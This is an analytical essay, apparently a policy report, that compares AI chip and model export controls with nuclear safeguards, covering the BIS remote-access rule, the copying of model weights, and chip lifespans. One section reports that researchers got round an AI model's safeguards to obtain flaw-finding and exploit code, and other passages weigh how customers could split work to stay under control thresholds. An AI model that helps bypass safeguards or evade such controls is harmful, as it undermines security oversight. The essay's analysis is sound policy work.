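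Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, need no licence because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese retailers and video companies use such systems heavily, so the exemption covers much ordinary business. But it depends on what a customer's software is for, which is the hardest thing for a cloud provider to establish. A company could run a recommender during the day and train a language model on the same chips at night. The training would need a licence, but the requirement could be enforced only if someone noticed the change in use.

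A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports, which are due monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore stock a Malaysian data centre without a licence under this provision, but it still falls under section 744.24 if it rents too much of that capacity to Chinese companies.

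BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement to persuade foundries that their chips are not restricted AI chips. And it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on model weights.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The rule counts computing power as significant above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance is a measure of a single chip, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. The export regulations define it as:

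TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions per second. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The operations per second on a data sheet already include this doubling, so that figure, in trillions, is simply multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

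The H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same at 8 bits, because it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. The regulations use the lower figure for ordinary calculations. Dividing the limit by a TPP based on the higher figure gives only half the correct number of chips.

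| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 330 |

Whichever chip the customer rents, 12,000,000 TPP allows at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. At 40 per cent of that peak, the total is:

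0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year

A developer at the limit of 760 H100s or 330 B200s could perform about 10^25 operations a year, or about twice that if it trained with 8-bit numbers. A run of 10^26 operations at 16 bits would take more than ten years. The Shanghai company in the earlier example, with 2,900 H100s, would be at almost four times the limit.

Renting 760 H100s costs about $20 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. With cooling, they draw about one megawatt, a small share of a modern data centre's power. Apex's reported prepayment of $4.2 billion would rent some 16,000 H100s even if it covered ten years. That is about 20 times the limit, so the rule clearly covers deals of that kind.

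A customer just below the limit can still do a lot. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed at this kind of arithmetic but slower connections. The same work would take 760 H100s about five months. V3 was among the best open-weight models when it came out at the end of 2024, and a developer today would have two more years of published methods to draw on. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments that preceded the final run, so a newcomer could not expect to produce the same model with five months of rented computing, though an experienced laboratory might.

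The limit works less well for inference. V3's weights, at 8 bits each, are slightly too big for the memory of a server with eight H100s, so each copy needs two servers. A customer at the limit could run about 47 copies, each answering many users at once. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, so one server can hold the model. A customer using H200s could therefore run about 94 copies within the same limit.

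### A line through a divisible good

BIS's "significant volume" sounds like the IAEA's "significant quantity", and both are round numbers that officials chose. The nuclear figure is tied to a physical threshold, whereas computing capability does not jump at BIS's figure of 12,000,000 TPP. A customer with 770 H100s needs a provider with a licence, but can do almost nothing that a customer with 750, just below the limit, cannot.

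The limit can be useful without identifying the point where computing power becomes dangerous, so this objection is not a serious one. A speed limit does not mark a physical threshold either, but it gives drivers and police the same number to go by. BIS needed a limit that covered rentals large enough for advanced AI and left most other customers alone, and any such limit would probably be partly arbitrary.

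A provider can apply a limit on TPP, which is a rate, more easily than a limit on total operations. It only has to add up the chips it has assigned, which it already does for billing, and it can refuse an order before any work begins. A limit on total operations would require it to meter each customer for months and guess whether separate jobs belonged to the same training run.

The drawback is that the limit does not count past use. A customer can stay just below it for years, accumulating 10^25 operations in the first year and 3 × 10^25 by the end of the third. The AI Diffusion Rule had used a cumulative measure for small purchases. According to an earlier Wiley alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an exception allowed each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. That allowance was more than twice the new limit, and a buyer could have kept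 the chips and added as many again the next year. But it applied only to buyers outside China and the other embargoed countries, so the two numbers do not show that BIS has become stricter with the same people.

The more obvious way to avoid the limit is to divide the work between places. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and when people responded by making many deposits of $9,000, Congress made it a crime to split deposits for that purpose. BIS's equivalent is its rule on "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the limit applies to the total across facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore cannot put 700 H100s in each of five connected buildings and treat them as five small rentals.

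How the rule applies is less clear when the customer divides the work among providers. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to finish a run of 10^25 operations in 100 days and rents from unrelated companies, staying just below the limit at each. Based on Epoch AI's trend for the efficiency lost when training is spread over distant sites, the developer would need six companies. A run of 10^26 would take about 90, and that many contracts would be hard to sign unnoticed. The sites would exchange copies of one model, so a lawyer could argue that the customer had linked them. But the rule depends on what the supplier or provider knows, and each provider would know about only its own contract.

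Law firms also word the limit differently. Wiley describes it as applying to computing power provided to "an entity" with the relevant headquarters, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A data centre could serve ten Chinese start-ups with 500 H100s each if the limit applies to each customer separately, but only one if it applies to their combined total. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which makes most sense if the limit applies to the combined total.

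The limit will also become outdated. In the days of the A100, it would have been 2,400 chips and affected few customers. At 330 B200s it affects more, and Nvidia already sells its related GB200 chips in racks of 72, so five racks exceed the limit. BIS will therefore have to keep revising it, as a regulator would have to revise a limit on operations. Lowering it to catch smaller projects would be burdensome. A limit of 100 H100s would require a licence for rentals costing less than $3 million a year, and BIS would have to review the applications.

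### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism is about how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The remark is about who drafted the rule rather than any fault in the text, but BIS staff will have to explain and enforce provisions that others wrote, and the rule lists them as the contacts for questions.

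BIS also acted without the usual advance notice and comment. CyberScoop reports that it used its powers under the 2018 act to issue an interim final rule, which agencies often reserve for emergencies. The haste is easy to justify, because months of notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and complete training runs. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Existing providers need their licences just four weeks later, so BIS will have to move quickly if the comments persuade it to change the limit or the definition of linked data centres.

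The lawyers at Morrison Foerster are more worried about earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese customers remotely, and they call several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of those projects "contestable". Providers had reason to rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and they now want to know whether officials might treat the projects as violations. The 90-day period only partly helps them, because it covers whether a service may continue, not whether it was lawful before.

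Another complaint is that the rule makes private companies investigate one another. BIS requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries, including on indirect ownership. An exporter selling to a Thai data centre may have no contract with the data centre's customers, let alone with the customers of a reseller. BIS's answer is the regulations' definition of knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly likely. Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter that asks no questions is therefore at risk, and has a much weaker defence than one that asks reasonable questions and is told convincing lies. That seems a fair division of the burden, though a customer that lies convincingly still gets the chips.

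Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for the five it singled out, and asks whether better enforcement of the old rules would have achieved as much. Public evidence, including the Megaspeed case and the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, supports some concern about Malaysia and Singapore. The reason for including Brazil is less clear. Better enforcement could not have stopped the commercial rentals that the old rules permitted, so the objection is stronger against the five-country licences, which mostly address smuggling, than against section 744.24.

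It is still unclear whether BIS can enforce that section abroad. Its main penalty is still a ban on future supplies, which leaves the chips already in Malaysia running. BIS has also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing under American export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. This presses governments that had declined to enforce American rules, but it may cause resentment. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

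The early commercial effects look large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, enough to rent about 480,000 H100s for a year. Cloud companies can fairly cite this figure as a loss, and supporters of the rule as evidence that it works. Both interpretations are uncertain for now, because delayed contracts may resume under a licence and some customers may have had other reasons to hesitate.

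SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas. According to the firm's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, so the laboratories have hardware to train on. If that figure includes cooling, it is roughly the power needed for a million H100s. Running the models abroad would not by itself avoid the rule, because BIS wrote it to cover both training and inference. But inference is easier to divide, because copies of a finished model do not need to communicate with one another. A company could place groups of copies with different providers and stay below 12,000,000 TPP at each, with almost none of the efficiency loss that comes from splitting a training run.

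## Model weights: a product that can be copied

A developer who sends someone a file of model weights still has the original, and the copy works exactly as well, whereas an enrichment plant that ships a cylinder of uranium no longer has that cylinder. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the copy can cross a border as data without going through customs. This is the clearest of the four differences between AI and nuclear material. How much it matters depends on whether the weights have left the developer's servers and on how many chips someone with a copy has to run it.

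### How long a copy takes

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in late October 2026, has a trillion, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). If a file stores each parameter in one byte:

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10^12 bits

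8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

An ordinary data-centre connection, at ten billion bits per second, transfers the whole model in about 13 minutes. A home connection of 100 million bits per second would take about 22 hours, and the file fits on a pocket-sized drive. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $210 million in chip time, which someone who copies the resulting file does not have to pay.

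An inventory also cannot reveal that a model's weights have been copied. The nuclear formula for material unaccounted for would give zero for a stolen model, because the developer has as many weights after the theft as before it. The developer therefore has to detect the act of copying, using records of network traffic or of who plugged in a drive.

Returning model weights also means little, because a company that hands back a drive full of them could have kept a copy, and nobody could prove that it hadn't. By contrast, when the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 and flew it to Tennessee, Kazakhstan no longer had that uranium.

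Limiting who receives a model's weights may do little to keep them from spreading. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could no longer find them all. It released the weights of the next version publicly.

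### Models that anyone can download

Chinese developers have released most of the strongest open-weight models, including the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. The original Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, like Large 4. Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model, on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Ergo on two coding tests.

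Once such a file is public, the government of the country it came from can do almost nothing to control who has it. Other governments can only discourage its use. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were building on Chinese open-weight models. They called for a ban on the models in federal contract work and warned that companies would need years to remove them later. No supplier of uranium has ever been in the position of the United States, whose export controls aim to keep AI from China while its own companies build on Chinese models.

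### Bomb designs and bomb material

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can answer that nuclear technology also includes information, which nuclear law controls. Under the US Department of Energy's "Part 810" rules, Americans need permission to assist many foreign nuclear programmes with advice, training or documents, even if no equipment leaves the country. The engineer Szuhsiung Ho recruited American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without that permission. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence.

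Such rules work badly once the information is public. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

The leak did little damage, because states seeking nuclear weapons have seldom been held back by the lack of a design. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Around the turn of the century, Libya bought drawings of a warhead, along with centrifuge parts, from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya never got an enrichment plant working, and in 2003 it gave up the programme and the drawings.

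Sastry and colleagues cite two works from 2014 for their claim that design information is often not enough, but both support it less directly than the citation implies. R. Scott Kemp's study of gas centrifuges, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, found that small teams in past enrichment programmes had often built working machines with fairly ordinary engineering and little foreign help. So skill and organisation mattered more than stolen blueprints. But Kemp's main conclusion was that supply controls cannot stop many states that are determined to enrich, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to model chip controls on them.

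Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* describes how much work on biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Staff at the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had written instructions for making an anthrax weapon, but they still needed years of work and experienced people from other sites.

Both works explain why instructions for making something are not enough to make it. Model weights, however, are the finished product, more like an assembled machine than a bomb design. Training a leading model takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, which is one reason newcomers with plenty of chips do worse than Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone who downloads the weights needs none of that knowledge to run them, only some chips and free software.

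Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence applies again when someone tries to do harm with the model. A person who learns from a model how to grow a pathogen still faces the same laboratory problems as the staff at Stepnogorsk, though the model's help might shorten the time needed to solve them. Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, and if a model can find a flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it, that code works as soon as a computer runs it.

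### Conditions that follow plutonium

Nuclear suppliers long ago faced the problem that a customer can turn a controlled good into something more dangerous. A large power reactor discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and about 1 per cent of that is plutonium. Those 200 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities, did not exist when the supplier shipped the uranium.

American supply agreements therefore cover the plutonium a customer produces as well as what it buys. The customer has to keep the plutonium under safeguards and needs American consent to reprocess the fuel or transfer it to another country. The same conditions apply to plutonium from a reactor that the United States supplied, even if the fuel came from elsewhere. If only half of a reactor's fuel is American, accountants apply the American conditions to half of the plutonium, as they do for uranium from different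 suppliers.

The system has failed at least once. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, although it had promised the two countries that it would use the reactor and the heavy water peacefully. India maintained that the test was a peaceful explosion. Later American agreements ruled out explosives of any kind.

Apart from such disputes over wording, the conditions work because plutonium is easy to track for most of its life. It forms inside fuel rods that inspectors have already counted and stays there until somebody dissolves them in a large, heavily shielded plant. A chip supplier that wanted the same rights over model weights trained on its chips would have to track a file that can be copied.

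### The American control on weights

The United States has tried once to control exports of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chip exports, also created export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 for weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence. Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners could have received them without a licence if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other embargoed countries. BIS would normally have refused licences for all other recipients.

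The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) came closest to nuclear practice in its treatment of weights made abroad. These came under American rules if the developer had produced them in a "plant" with US-controlled chips as a major component. Lawyers had long used this wording for factories, and the rule applied it to data centres, with the weights as the product. The conditions still applied if someone later fine-tuned the weights (trained them further for a particular purpose) or compressed them, much as conditions on plutonium still apply after chemical processing.

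BIS warned cloud companies that weights trained for certain foreign customers were likely to cross borders "due to their digital nature". Anyone storing controlled weights abroad under the rule had to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only returns answers to users' questions. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 500,000 bits per second, which is 20,000 times slower than the line in the earlier example and slower than most home broadband.

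The control exempted open-weight models, so a developer in Malaysia that had trained a model on American chips could have freed it from every American condition by publishing its weights. No nuclear agreement lets a country free plutonium from safeguards by distributing it more widely. The exemption was still sensible, since a licence requirement for a file that anyone can already download would burden only people who obey the law.

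BIS applied the same reasoning to closed models. Perkins Coie notes that the control excluded any closed model trained on fewer operations than it would take to match the best open one. Each better open model from DeepSeek or Moonshot could therefore have removed some American models from control. A closed model built on an open one came under control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. For a total of 4 × 10^26 operations, the extra training would have had to exceed 10^26.

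Enforcement would have been difficult too. Laboratories can often tell from the mix of isotopes in a plutonium sample what kind of reactor it came from and how long the fuel was in the reactor. But a model weight is a number that looks the same whether an Nvidia or a Huawei chip calculated it, so officials would have had to rely on what they knew about the data centre.

Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of early 2025. But by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, so the threshold would not have restricted the export of their weights.

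Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days before that the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally repealed the original rule in the November 2026 rule on rented computing, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed. For about 18 months, from the compliance date to the repeal, it was therefore illegal to export the weights of a sufficiently large closed model without a licence, but the department's policy made it safe in practice.

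### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Between those two dates the same department imposed a much harsher control on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. On the afternoon of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

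The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a foreign user who had lost access to Fable could have used a Chinese model for this task. The government may have worried more about what else Fable would do once its safeguards were bypassed, but it did not explain its concern in any detail in its letter.

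The Commerce Department often writes to chip companies telling them they need a licence to supply certain customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because it applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two other new features. The department treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights, and it treated using the model over the internet as an export, contrary to its own advisory opinions on cloud software. One of the legal grounds it gave concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and is hard to apply to a Canadian lawyer, for example. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

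Nuclear rules on know-how already restricted foreigners working inside the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule had also restricted people by nationality, but it exempted the permanent staff of companies from the United States and its listed partners. The June order at first made no such exception, even for the engineers who had built the model.

On 26 June the department allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to future models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said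 the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

The order was legally shaky, but it was a very informative test of control. Anthropic could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours because the weights had never left servers that it or its cloud partners ran. Mistral could not do that with Large 4, nor could Moonshot with Kimi K2. A closed model used over the internet is like rented computing power in that the supplier can cut off any customer at any time. It even has an advantage over rented chips, because the customer does not leave with the weights. Copying threatens this arrangement only if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

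### China's draft controls

China began drafting its own controls on AI technology in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

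China's approach is almost the opposite of the June order, which stopped foreigners from using a model even though its weights were not being moved. China's approach suits a copyable product better because it concentrates on the transfer of the weights, which nobody can undo. The AI Diffusion Rule had made the same choice and did not restrict access through an interface.

The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. If publishing new weights counts as such an export, Beijing could intervene just before release, the last point at which a government can stop the file from spreading. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse is one of its aims. If the ministry used this power often, it would hurt some of China's most successful AI companies, which have won foreign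 users by giving their models away.

### Learning from a model's answers

If access to a strong model is unrestricted, a developer can reproduce part of its ability without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer collects the model's answers to many questions and trains a second, usually smaller model to give similar ones. This takes much less computing than training the first model did.

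DeepSeek described a legitimate case in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics and programming. Even at 20 kilobytes each, the examples would total 16 gigabytes, less than 2 per cent of the size of a trillion-parameter model's file. DeepSeek was distilling its own model. A company can do the same to a competitor's model by paying for access, though most American developers' terms forbid it.

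A limit on how fast data leaves a server does not prevent customers from copying a model through its answers, since the server has to send those answers anyway. Providers can look for customers who ask enormous numbers of systematic questions, suspend their accounts, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Customers can respond by spreading their questions over many accounts. Nuclear trade has no equivalent, since a country that imports nuclear electricity learns nothing from it about how to enrich uranium.

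Distillation would also have been hard to cover with a rule about derived products. The AI Diffusion Rule applied to modified weights and to weights produced with American chips. A new model trained on Claude's answers with Huawei chips falls into neither category. But a distilled model is a weaker product than a stolen one, because it usually performs worse than the original, especially on problems unlike those in its training examples. Its developer also needs a decent model to start from and some chips to train it on. A company that relies on distillation stays behind the one it copies, at least in the abilities it copies.

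### What it takes to run a copy

The main reply to worries about copying, that weights are useless without chips, holds for large-scale use but not for small-scale use. If inference needs a lot of hardware, a government that controls chips still controls how widely anyone can use a model, regardless of who has the weights.

The first requirement is enough memory to hold the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs two servers of eight chips each. At $3 an hour each, the sixteen chips rent for $48 an hour. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually lowers quality a little, fits the model into one server. Both arrangements are far below the November rule's limit of about 760 H100s, and any sizeable company or criminal gang could afford either.

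One copy can also serve many users at once. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that its online service produced 168 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in one day, using an average of about 1,800 H800 chips. Each user received about 21 tokens a second, so the service was producing roughly 90,000 streams of text at once on average, or about 50 per chip.

| Simultaneous streams | H800s needed | Cost per day at $3 per chip-hour |
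|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 20 | about $1,400 |
| 100,000 | about 2,000 | about $140,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20,000 | about $1.4 million |

These numbers are rough for 2026. Agents that work through long tasks keep far more text in memory than a chatbot does, which reduces the number of streams per chip, while newer chips and better software increase it. DeepSeek's model also takes relatively little compute to run, since it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

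In the interview with Huang, Patel worried that a Chinese laboratory might run a million copies of a dangerous model instead of a thousand. If a copy means one stream of work, a thousand copies need about 20 chips and a million need about 20,000. No export control will keep 20 chips from anybody. Twenty thousand is a large purchase, but only about 3 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. A Chinese laboratory with government support could probably get that many. A gang or a small state would struggle to buy them, or to rent them unnoticed.

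The number of chips someone has therefore limits how much they can use copied weights. This limit matters most for jobs that need a great many copies, such as serving a whole country or running a large research programme. Someone looking for flaws in one power company's software might need only a few hundred streams.

Smaller models hardly need data-centre chips. Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop in November. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, less than many computer games. Such models are much weaker than Fable or Large 4, but no register of AI chips would include the machines that run them.

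## Depreciation: how long chips stay valuable and what that changes

Estimates of how long an AI chip stays useful run from one year to ten, largely because people measure different things. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, has aged in five different ways:

1. Physical life is how long the chip works. Most A100s from 2020 probably still do.
2. Book life is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. A company that bought A100s in 2020 and chose five or six years has now written them down to little or nothing.
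3. Rental value is what customers pay for an hour of use. For the A100 it has fallen by about two-thirds since 2020, although it rose in 2026.
4. Usefulness for frontier training is how much the chip adds to a leading developer's next big run. An A100 now adds very little.
5. Absolute ability is how good a model the chip can help to train or run. This has increased, because methods have improved while the chip has stayed the same.

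Critics who say that chips depreciate too fast for nuclear-style control usually mean that chips quickly lose rental value or usefulness for frontier training. A chip's physical lifespan and absolute performance matter more to a government worried about misuse. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) finds similar confusion among investors, who argue about a chip's cost, earning power, resale price and replacement cost without saying which they mean.

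### Half-lives and reactor lives

A half-life is the time it takes for half the atoms of a radioactive material to decay. It is about 704 million years for uranium-235 and 24,100 years for plutonium-239, so plutonium made in a reactor 60 years ago still has 99.8 per cent of its plutonium-239. Plutonium also ages as traces of a shorter-lived form turn into americium and radiation slowly damages the metal, but American weapons laboratories concluded in 2006 that most plutonium bomb cores last at least 85 years.

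Nuclear equipment is durable too. American regulators initially licensed reactors for 40 years, have extended most licences to 60 and have approved a few for 80. Gas centrifuges, the closest nuclear equivalent of chips, can run for decades. Newer centrifuges enrich far more uranium than early ones, but a bomb still takes the same amount of uranium, so an old centrifuge is as useful to a bomb-maker as when it was new.

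Tritium is the exception. Many warheads contain a few grams of this radioactive form of hydrogen, which increases the force of the explosion. It has a half-life of 12.3 years:

share remaining after t years = 2^(−t / 12.3)

A warhead therefore loses about 5.5 per cent of its tritium a year, and its owner has to keep replenishing it. The United States closed its last tritium-producing reactor in 1988 and did not resume production until 2003. By then decay had left about 43 per cent of the original stock. The gap caused no crisis because the country was dismantling thousands of warheads and could reuse their tritium.

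Tritium, the nuclear material most like chips in its short life, is outside the inspection system that people want to copy. Supplier states restrict tritium exports, but the IAEA does not apply safeguards to it because it cannot sustain a chain reaction.

### How often chips fail

The most quoted figures on chip failure come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta traced 148 of them to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' memory. Scaled up to a year:

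220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent

Meta was counting interruptions, though some commentators treat this as the share of chips that die each year. One fault can stop the whole run, and engineers can often clear it by restarting the machine. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and the cluster did useful training more than 90 per cent of the time.

Interruptions may also be getting rarer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a run on about 32,000 chips. The Llama 3 figures give about 3.8, assuming eight chips per server.

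Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, provides longer records. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Machines of both types were available more than 99 per cent of the time. Each H100 had serious memory errors about three times as often as each A100. The researchers suspect this is because the H100 has more memory. But the chips have spare rows of memory, and a reset can replace a faulty row with a spare.

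*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Delta's staff had to replace six chips, an annual rate of 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s. The H100 rate is uncertain because it implies only two replacements in under five months. Delta's chips were also busy only about half the time, so a company that trains models around the clock might have to replace more.

Chips can last for years even under heavy use, which is reassuring for owners. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that staff at the French supercomputer Jean Zay keep chips busy 85 to 94 per cent of the time for five or six years, then move them to lighter work for several more. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. Only one V100 failed. The paper gives a higher overall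 failure rate of 6.25 per cent because it includes the failures of five processors of another kind and two network cards.

Zeoli says that cloud companies have retired old Nvidia chips for reasons other than failure: the K80 at about seven years old, the V100 on Microsoft's cloud at about eight, and the P100 on Google's at about nine.

These records contradict the claim that heavy use wears out a chip within three years. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University bases that claim on a remark by an unnamed Google architect, who said that a chip lasts one to two years at normal workloads and three at most (Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*). Zeoli traces the remark to a single post from 2024 and notes that Google's head of infrastructure has since described seven- and eight-year-old TPUs as fully used. If owners replace 1 per cent of their chips a year, 95 per cent of the original chips still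 work after five years. Even if all of Meta's chip-related interruptions had been permanent failures, 62 per cent would still work after five years.

### What company accounts show

A company that buys a $40,000 chip and depreciates it over four years records a cost of $10,000 a year. Rajgopal explains that if the company assumes eight years instead, the yearly cost halves and reported profit rises, even though the chip and its price are the same. Most large cloud companies used to assume that servers last three or four years and now assume five or six (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*).

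In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that Nvidia's product cycle is only two or three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Kshirsagar reached a similar conclusion, but his concern was that the accounting lets large companies sell AI below its real cost while customers are choosing suppliers. Kshirsagar's better argument is that an owner of H100s may lose business to an owner of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which run models four to five times as fast, even if every H100 still works.

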